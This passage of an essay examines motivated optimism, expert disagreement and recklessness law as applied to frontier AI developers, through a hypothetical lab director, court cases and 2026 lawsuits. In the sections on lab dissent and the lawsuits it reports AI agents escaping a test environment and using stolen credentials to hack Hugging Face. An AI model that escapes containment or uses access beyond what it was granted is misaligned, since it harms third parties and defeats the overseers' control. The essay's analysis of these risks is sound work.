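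The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their homes through public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

The managers were no quicker to sell than the others during the boom. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacement homes per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the analysts and eight for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was statistically significant after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers was not. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either of the other groups.

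Rising incomes could be part of the explanation. The managers' average income at the time of a purchase was about 37% higher in the boom than before it, while the analysts' was only 16% higher. But someone who expects prices to collapse has little reason to buy a second home just because she can afford one, and Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes than the others did.

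The study is good evidence that most of the managers were sincere about house prices in general, but not that they were sincere about everything they sold. They were not subprime borrowers themselves, so we can infer little from their homes about what they thought of loans to people with poor credit. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put together mortgage investments called those investments garbage. A trader could honestly expect house prices to keep rising while knowing that a particular bundle of loans was bad.

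It is also weaker evidence that self-interest caused their optimism. Their pay may have made them optimistic, but people who were already optimistic may also have chosen to work in mortgages. Cheng and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between causes with their tests, and that even someone who considered all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. The tort experiments are better evidence of causation because the researchers randomly assigned who would benefit from which belief, but the participants had little to lose by being wrong.

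### Blaming the inquiry or blaming the act

Clifford holds the shipowner guilty because he stifled his doubts. The same reasoning applies to a director who told her staff to stop sending her worrying results. It applies less well to Babcock's students, who may not have noticed any doubts. If a person never knowingly did anything wrong in forming her belief, Rosen and Zimmerman's argument from earlier failures would clear her of all blame.

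However, once the director learns about the bias, she can be at fault for doing nothing about it. Suppose she has read that people judge their own case better after writing down its weaknesses, which would take her an afternoon. If she skips this exercise before exposing everyone to a risk of death, her critics can fault that particular decision, even if she felt no doubt at the time.

Another approach, which Duff takes with practical indifference, is to treat the act itself as an expression of what the person cares about. If the shipowner would have had the hull surveyed before his own daughter sailed, then accepting weaker evidence for the emigrants shows that their lives matter less to him. A critic can make this point without finding an earlier moment when he silenced a doubt. Similarly, a director might accept any explanation for a failed test but never question a test that her system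 passed. She may not notice this, but it shows that she wants to launch more than she wants to know whether launching is safe.

A critic who takes this approach has to be careful about what they infer from the belief. A mother who lends her son the car may overrate his driving because she loves him. She endangers other people on the road, but it would be unfair to accuse her of contempt for them. The securitisation managers also risked their own savings on the belief that house prices would hold up, so that belief is poor evidence that they cared less about other people's money than about their own.

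The two approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same person. Suppose a director deleted an alarming memo years ago but has welcomed every test since. She mishandled evidence, but she may now show real concern for the people she endangers. If she still underestimates the risk because her estimate leaves out the memo's contents, Clifford would hold her responsible, while Duff would give more weight to what she has done since.

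### Money, competition and dissent in AI laboratories

Many people who help build frontier AI have money at stake. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion in shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. A rise in that value rewards employees whether they work on safety or products.

An executive who keeps all her wealth in her laboratory's shares shows that she expects the company to prosper if there is no catastrophe, but this is very weak evidence of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. The managers who bought houses did show that they believed in the market, because a house loses value when the market crashes. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, the executive would lose nothing extra by having kept her shares, because money would be useless to her anyway.

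Competition can also give a laboratory a reason to reach a convenient conclusion. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause has a sound rationale, since a precaution may achieve less once another developer has released a system that poses the same danger. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and the company would benefit if they decided that the safeguards were not.

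How a laboratory treats employees who disagree may be more revealing, though outsiders can find it hard to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By 1 October the company had parted ways with three employees. It told a reporter that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

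ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It was not more specific about what the researchers had done.

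Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have broken a rule about how to do it. To judge whether the rule was the real reason, one would want to know exactly what information the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches unrelated to safety. OpenAI also asked METR to investigate, which counts in its favour, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

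The researchers also feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company had good reasons for the dismissals. Suppose three engineers notice a flaw, and each independently has a 60% chance of reporting it. There is a 94% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 20%, the figure falls to 49%. Executives who hear fewer warnings will probably become more optimistic, and their optimism will be sincere.

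### What the director can say in reply

The director's lawyers could point out that having a motive does not make her wrong. Whether the shipowner's hull was sound did not depend on the cost of an overhaul, and the director's 2% may be exactly right. But her stake does affect how far other people should rely on her opinion. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If a disinterested reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones, her approval raises the chance that this one is safe from 50% to 90%. If a reviewer with shares approves 90% of safe systems and 60% of dangerous ones, her approval raises it only to 60%, even if both reviewers are perfectly honest.

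Critics have motives too. A competitor might profit from rules that slow the director down, a campaigner might raise more money when people are frightened, and a dismissed researcher has a reputation to defend. Babcock's students favoured their own side, whichever it was. So the director's bias doesn't prove that the critics are right, or that the truth lies halfway between them. But the critics' bias doesn't relieve her of the duty to check. If a rival shipping line had started the rumours about the hull, the shipowner would still have needed a survey before letting the emigrants board.

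Her accusers' most difficult problem is proving that self-interest caused her estimate. An experiment can show that taking a side shifts the average guess, but not which participants it affected, since some of the students who favoured the motorcyclist would have guessed high anyway. Similarly, nobody can find out what the director would have believed if she had owned no shares. A prosecutor could therefore seldom prove beyond reasonable doubt that self-interest was the cause, and a moral critic should also be slow to claim it.

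Neither has to settle that question to find fault with how she handled the evidence. They can compare her estimate with her files and check whether she applied the same standards to good news and bad. Her shares are a reason to look closely at those files, but they can't tell from the shares what the files contain.

### Signs of a motivated belief

How the director treats a rule she set in advance is one sign of whether self-interest has shaped her optimism. Before testing begins, she might write down which results would stop the launch and give the final decision to someone without shares. Because she already hopes to launch, she could set the limit too generously, so somebody else should check it before the results arrive. If the system then fails and she changes the rule, she may have a good reason, since tests can be faulty. The change is more suspicious if she looked for faults in the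 test only after the system failed it.

People can easily make this mistake sincerely by repeating failed tests. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous system 10% of the time, and the director treats each failure as a glitch and reruns the test until the system passes, up to five runs in all. If the runs are independent, a dangerous system has a 41% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁵). She might have an honest explanation for every failure. She could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand how many times to run the test and counting every result.

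It also matters whether she ever wrote down the case against herself. Babcock and colleagues found that doing this helped when warnings did not. A director who has tried seriously should be able to give the best argument that her risk is 15%, in a form her critics would recognise. If she can produce only objections that nobody holds, she probably hasn't looked very hard.

Outside review is useful because people are poor at noticing their own bias. A reviewer is more likely to find what the director has missed if the fee does not depend on the answer and the reviewer can choose the tests and publish the results. But a reviewer who hopes for another contract may also become optimistic, so hiring a reviewer proves little by itself.

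The director's response to an unwelcome review is better evidence. If the reviewer puts the risk at 8%, the director might delay the launch and go through the disagreement line by line, or she might look for another reviewer. A shipowner who keeps hiring surveyors until the fourth certifies the hull may sincerely believe that surveyor, but he also knows that the first three disagreed.

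## Relying on the optimistic side when experts disagree

Suppose the shipowner had hired four surveyors at the start, in good faith, and two said the hull was sound and two said it was rotten. Whichever pair he followed, he could truthfully say that qualified people agreed with him. The director is in a similar position, because people who have studied AI for years disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

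### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts considered two possible worlds. In one, progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median forecasts:

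| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians look far lower than the estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if nobody took new precautions, and 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective ones. But they could count a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion, as catastrophic. The catastrophe that the panel considered would kill about 800 million people, so the same person could consistently give both estimates.

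Medians and averages also hide how far apart individuals are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, even after three rounds in which they read one another's reasons.

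*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also identifies a lack of evidence on how to measure emerging risks and on how far precautions reduce them in practice, and these measurements would settle the dispute.

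The disagreement dates back to at least 2022, when a forecasting tournament compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

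Critics thought the survey's wording encouraged worry. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he found many of the questions written from an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts responds to such doubts in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and concluded that they were not very concerned about an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already.

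### Why they disagree, and whether talking helps

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see future AI as a tool without goals of its own that people can turn off if it misbehaves. Those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

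The least worried experts tended to know the least about research on AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the correlation between the two was weak (−0.23 for that concept), and people already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten, mostly from one fellowship, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

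Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, ranging from a leading researcher's case for concern to a news story that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed anyone's mind.

A longer attempt brought together 22 concerned and sceptical participants to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would most change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other, and that one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one of the 20 percentage points between them. The groups were closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30%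 chance and the concerned group 40%, so part of their disagreement is about how soon the harm would come.

Discussion can change opinions in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from around 50% to 70% at a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book warning of extinction from AI. But the audience had chosen to attend, and they were far more worried than most researchers to begin with. The director cannot count on another round of meetings to get her critics and supporters to agree before her launch.

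### How an outsider can choose between experts

The director is a specialist, but her investors are not, and her jurors would not be. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how non-specialists could reasonably choose between rival experts. They can listen to the arguments, count how many other experts agree, see how other experts rate each one's competence, consider who has an interest in the answer, and check past predictions.

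An outsider who does not understand the technical arguments can still notice whether one expert answers the other's objections. In the dispute about AI, a sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence has not answered the argument based on it. This is only a rough guide, because an expert who is quick to answer objections can still be wrong.

Goldman warns against just counting experts. If a guru has a thousand followers who would believe whatever he said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Ten safety researchers who learned the subject from the same teacher may give an outsider little more evidence than the teacher alone, and ten engineers who all rely on one laboratory's internal report may give little more than the report. Reputation doesn't settle the matter either, because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of catastrophe, shared the Turing Award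 with LeCun, who dismisses it. Both camps also have interests at stake, the director in her shares and her critics in their careers.

Goldman thought an expert's past predictions might be an outsider's best evidence of whether to trust that expert. Somebody who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, though some experts have made forecasts about AI that outsiders can check.

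Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which three-quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The full group's median forecasts for five tests of AI's research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

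Questions like these can help an outsider see which experts best understand what AI can do. But an expert who correctly predicts that AI will become very capable can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Similarly, an engineer could have predicted how fast cars would become without knowing how many people they would kill.

### Disagreement among equals

Experts face a different problem when an equally well-informed person disagrees with them. In a case from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. The first friend can't assume that the second made the mistake just because he reached a different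 answer. She would need some independent reason, such as knowing that he was drunk. If he had said $450, more than the entire bill, she could reasonably dismiss his answer.

Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If the first friend added correctly, the figures on the bill still support her answer, and she may be entitled to more confidence than the friend who made a mistake. Two people who have both misread their evidence also don't become reasonable by meeting halfway. If the director says 2% and her deputy says 4%, but their files support 15%, agreeing on 3% would not make their estimate reasonable.

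Kelly's objection is sound, but it helps a reviewer who examines the files afterwards more than it helps the director beforehand. The director and the specialists who disagree with her each think their own reasoning is good. On the evidence-relative standard, their disagreement is also part of her evidence.

A developer may deny that the experts who disagree with her are her equals, perhaps because they misunderstand how AI systems work. But if her only reason is that they think her system is dangerous, she is like someone who assumes a friend added wrongly just because their totals differ. On Christensen's view, she should judge the experts on something outside the dispute, such as whether they correctly predicted how her previous systems would behave.

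### Two bodies of medical opinion

English law has long had a rule for doctors who follow one side of a professional disagreement. In 1954 John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no drug to relax his muscles, and nobody held him down, so the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors routinely used relaxants, while others thought the drugs themselves were dangerous. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper, even if other doctors disagreed. The jury found for the hospital.

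The House of Lords limited that rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Without the limit, the director could defend herself by calling a few distinguished experts who shared her optimism. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with croup and twice had serious trouble breathing. The doctor did not come when a nurse called, and Patrick later suffered brain damage. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, which was the only thing that could have saved him. Experts disagreed about whether leaving the tube out would have been acceptable.

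Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court must be satisfied that such experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a judge may reject a professional opinion because it cannot withstand logical analysis. Patrick had seemed well between the attacks, and inserting a tube in a small child carried its own risks, so this was not such a case and the claim failed.

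Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave the example of an earlier case about solicitors in Hong Kong. When completing a property deal, they usually handed the money to the other side's solicitor in return for a promise to deliver the documents. One solicitor ran off with the money. The practice was almost universal, but it was still negligent because the danger was obvious and the solicitors could easily have avoided it. Frontier developers could likewise be negligent even if they all followed the same testing routine.

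Under *Bolitho*, the director would have to produce the optimists' reasons, and those reasons would have to apply to her system. Field found that 42% of his respondents thought human-surpassing AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who is optimistic for that reason doesn't help a director who believes she has built such a system. Another 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. A court could ask what would happen if the system had copied itself to other computers, or if a hospital depended on it. An expert with a good answer would help her much more than one who had never considered the question.

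The analogy with medicine is also imperfect because patients can usually refuse treatment, unlike the people the director endangers. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks, even if other doctors would have kept quiet.

Medicine also has track records. Witnesses in *Bolam* could put the risk of a fracture at about one in 10,000 because doctors had given the treatment many times. Two schools of doctors that disagree can compare what happened to thousands of patients, but nobody can do the same with thousands of frontier AI launches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk. A doctor who follows the wrong school also injures one patient at a time, and the profession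 can learn from the result.

*Bolam* and *Bolitho* concern civil negligence, though their principles also help decide whether a defendant breached a duty in prosecutions for gross negligence manslaughter. They don't settle whether a known risk was reasonable to take, but a jury considering recklessness would face similar expert evidence. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a legal scholar, expects "dueling experts" in civil cases against developers. He thinks the jury would have to decide how risky the developers should have thought their own system was, not how likely AI is to cause extinction overall. An expert's estimate of the risk from all AI over the next century would therefore need a lot of explanation to help either side.

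### When any one developer can go ahead

A doctor's excessive optimism affects only her own patients. But if five laboratories can each launch a dangerous system, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose five developers can each carry out the same project, whose true net value is −1. They are all honest, but each one's estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead if her estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and has about a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all five correctly hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. The group can do badly even if nobody is reckless or biased, because whether the project goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate.

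The effect is weaker if the developers tend to make the same mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they may all go ahead or all hold back, so adding more developers makes little difference. At the extreme, five identical errors are no more dangerous than one. But pooling their estimates is then less useful as well:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
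| At least one of five goes ahead | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| The average of the five estimates favours going ahead | 1% | 10% | 16% |

AI developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and face similar commercial pressures, so their errors are probably correlated. That reduces the curse, but it also makes agreement among five laboratories less reassuring than it would be if their errors were independent.

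Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a vote. If the errors were independent and a majority had to approve, the bad project would go ahead only 3% of the time. Developers who could not talk to one another could each demand a larger expected benefit. If each went ahead only when her estimate was above about 0.8, the chance that any of the five launched would fall back to 16%. A project whose true value was +1 would still go ahead about 99% of the time, because it would need only one developer's approval.

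The example treats all five launches as the same project with the same value, but the director's safeguards may be better than the others', and she may know something they don't. Still, if four competent laboratories have examined much the same system and decided against launching it, she should ask what they noticed rather than treat her own confidence as proof that they were timid.

### The best case for the optimists

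The same arithmetic is a reason not to give every pessimist a veto. If the project's true value is +1 and any of five reviewers can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time. Similarly, a shipping line that sailed only when every surveyor was satisfied would cancel many worthwhile voyages.

Optimists can also point to the superforecasters, who have better records than most experts and were much less worried in 2022. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried. These are reasons to discount the highest figures. But superforecasters earned their records on questions with answers a few months or years away, and they are not optimistic about everything. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause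 at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62%.

The strongest argument for relying on the optimistic side is that people would die while everyone waited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes how the panel considered the benefits of AI in June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. With rapid progress, American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 instead of 85, and advanced economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice as fast as they have recently.

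Someone who holds back a safe system for a year may therefore be responsible for many deaths. If the delay postponed that entire reduction in disease, about 1.1 million more people would die. To prevent as many expected deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by about 0.14 percentage points. The calculation covers only three diseases, so the true number of deaths from waiting could be much higher. But many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would prevent many of these deaths soon, because poverty and weak health systems are major causes.

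However, the director can't combine the optimists' estimate of risk with the enthusiasts' estimate of benefits. The panel's lowest estimates of catastrophe are for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant and the medical gains are modest. If she expects her system to transform medicine, she should start from the figures for rapid progress, which include a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050.

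### Averaging the experts

Suppose the director asks ten equally qualified specialists how likely her own system is to cause a catastrophe. Six agree with her that the risk is 2%, and four say it is 20%. The majority view and the median are both 2%, but the average is 9.2%. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, using the average instead of the median raises the expected death toll from 20,000 to 92,000.

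The average is the better guide if one group understands the system and the other doesn't, and she can't tell which is which. She would then have a 60% chance of facing a 2% risk and a 40% chance of facing a 20% risk, which gives an overall risk of 9.2%. The median doesn't reflect how worried the minority is, so it would still be 2% if the four dissenters had said 90%.

Other ways of averaging can give very different results. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had medians of 20% and 0.12%, and the ordinary average of these is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives about 1.7%. That method makes more sense when everyone has a slightly different view of the same evidence. It is harder to justify when experts hold two incompatible pictures of what AI is, as Field found, because an even chance that the concerned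 group is right already implies a risk of about 10%. One would have to be about 91% sure that the sceptics were right to bring the weighted average of the two figures down to 2%.

If the director accepts the experts' average estimate for her own system, she can no longer say she believes the risk is 2%, and she would have to justify a risk of about 9%. If she sincerely dismisses the four dissenters without a good reason to trust the other six more, she may be negligent about the difference between 2% and 9%.

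The panel's medians don't show that her 2% is too low, because they cover all AI systems, while her estimate covers one launch. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert expects only a 1% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If she means mass death on that scale, she is more pessimistic than the median expert, since she gives her launch alone a 2% chance of causing it.

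## The charge of recklessness against frontier AI developers

The director is invented, but real developers face similar accusations. In 2026 two American states and a group of nonprofits sued companies that build frontier AI, relying partly on what the companies' leaders had said about its dangers. All three cases are civil, so the defendants could face court orders, penalties or damages, but not prison.

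### What the plaintiffs allege

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". Its claims include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, and selling a defective product without adequate warnings. It mostly alleges past harms, including that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and made teenagers addicted. But it also argues that Altman and OpenAI knew AI might cause human extinction and released their product anyway.

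Of Florida's claims, gross negligence is the closest to criminal recklessness. The state alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of a great danger. Because of the words "should have been aware," the state could win without proving what Altman knew. Under Florida's trade-practices statute, a violation is "willful" if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. An honest belief that ChatGPT was safe would therefore protect Altman much less against these claims than in a manslaughter trial.

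On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction to stop the companies from developing advanced AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly". It also quotes Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

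California's Attorney General sued OpenAI four days later over the agents that escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the allegations as deception and recklessness, but the legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

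These are one side's allegations, and the two San Francisco suits were less than a month old in early December 2026. None of the plaintiffs has to prove criminal recklessness, but a prosecutor trying to prove it would probably start with the same evidence.

### How the developers justify continuing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the danger from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster, as in a roll of the dice. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he expects enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He also thinks Anthropic makes other companies' systems safer by showing that responsible practices work, which leads competitors to copy them in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a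 responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and a higher standard of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

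Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day, 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and mention scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

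Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

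### Aware of which risk?

The charge against these developers has the same elements as the charge against the director, but the developers and their critics disagree about more of them:

| Element | What the developers say | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | AI in general could cause a catastrophe | Fact: what each leader believed about the company's own systems |
| Substantial risk | The right choices can make the risk very small | Fact: how large it is now. Value: how small is small enough when the harm is so great |
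| Rivals | Others would build anyway, perhaps less carefully | Fact: how rivals would respond. Value: whether that justifies adding to the danger |
| Safeguards | They work, or will with enough time | Fact |
| Weighing | The benefits make it right to continue | Value |
| Gross deviation | Other leading developers do much the same | Fact: what careful developers do. Value: how far below that is "gross" |

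Awareness looks like the easiest element to prove. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI describes itself as "clear-eyed about the risks". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the situation called for "extreme caution" and that AI was becoming harder to understand and control, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports.

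But a defendant has to be aware of a risk in his own conduct, and Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, whoever builds it. Suppose, for illustration, that the 25% were the combined risk from the five companies the nonprofits sued, and that each contributed equally and independently. Each company's share would be about 5.6% (1 − 0.75^(1/5)). If each launched ten systems, the risk from any one launch would be just under 0.6%. Dividing the risk this way makes each launch look safer, but the total risk from all fifty is still 25%.

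Amodei could go further and say that his company lowers the risk. A fire chief can think his town has a 25% chance of burning down this summer without thinking that he adds to the danger. If Amodei believes the chance of disaster is 25% with Anthropic and would be 30% without it, he believes his work makes people safer. A critic might accept the 25% but think it would be only 20% without Anthropic. The quotation in the complaint is equally consistent with both views, so a prosecutor would need evidence of how much risk Amodei thought Anthropic's own systems added.

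Florida has a similar difficulty with Altman. It quotes his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but believing this does not show that he knew a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicide, just as thinking about disease did not make the animal shipper aware that waves might wash the animals overboard. The Florida Attorney General also quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which is more useful evidence because the company acknowledged in it that the model might give advice on committing crimes.

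The employees' criticisms could even help the executives. Several told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If so, the executives may be negligent, because they ought to know what their researchers know, but they are not reckless about a danger they have not grasped. This defence weakens once the warnings reach them. An executive who knows that many of her own researchers consider a model too dangerous to release can hardly say the possibility never occurred to her, even if she thinks they are wrong.

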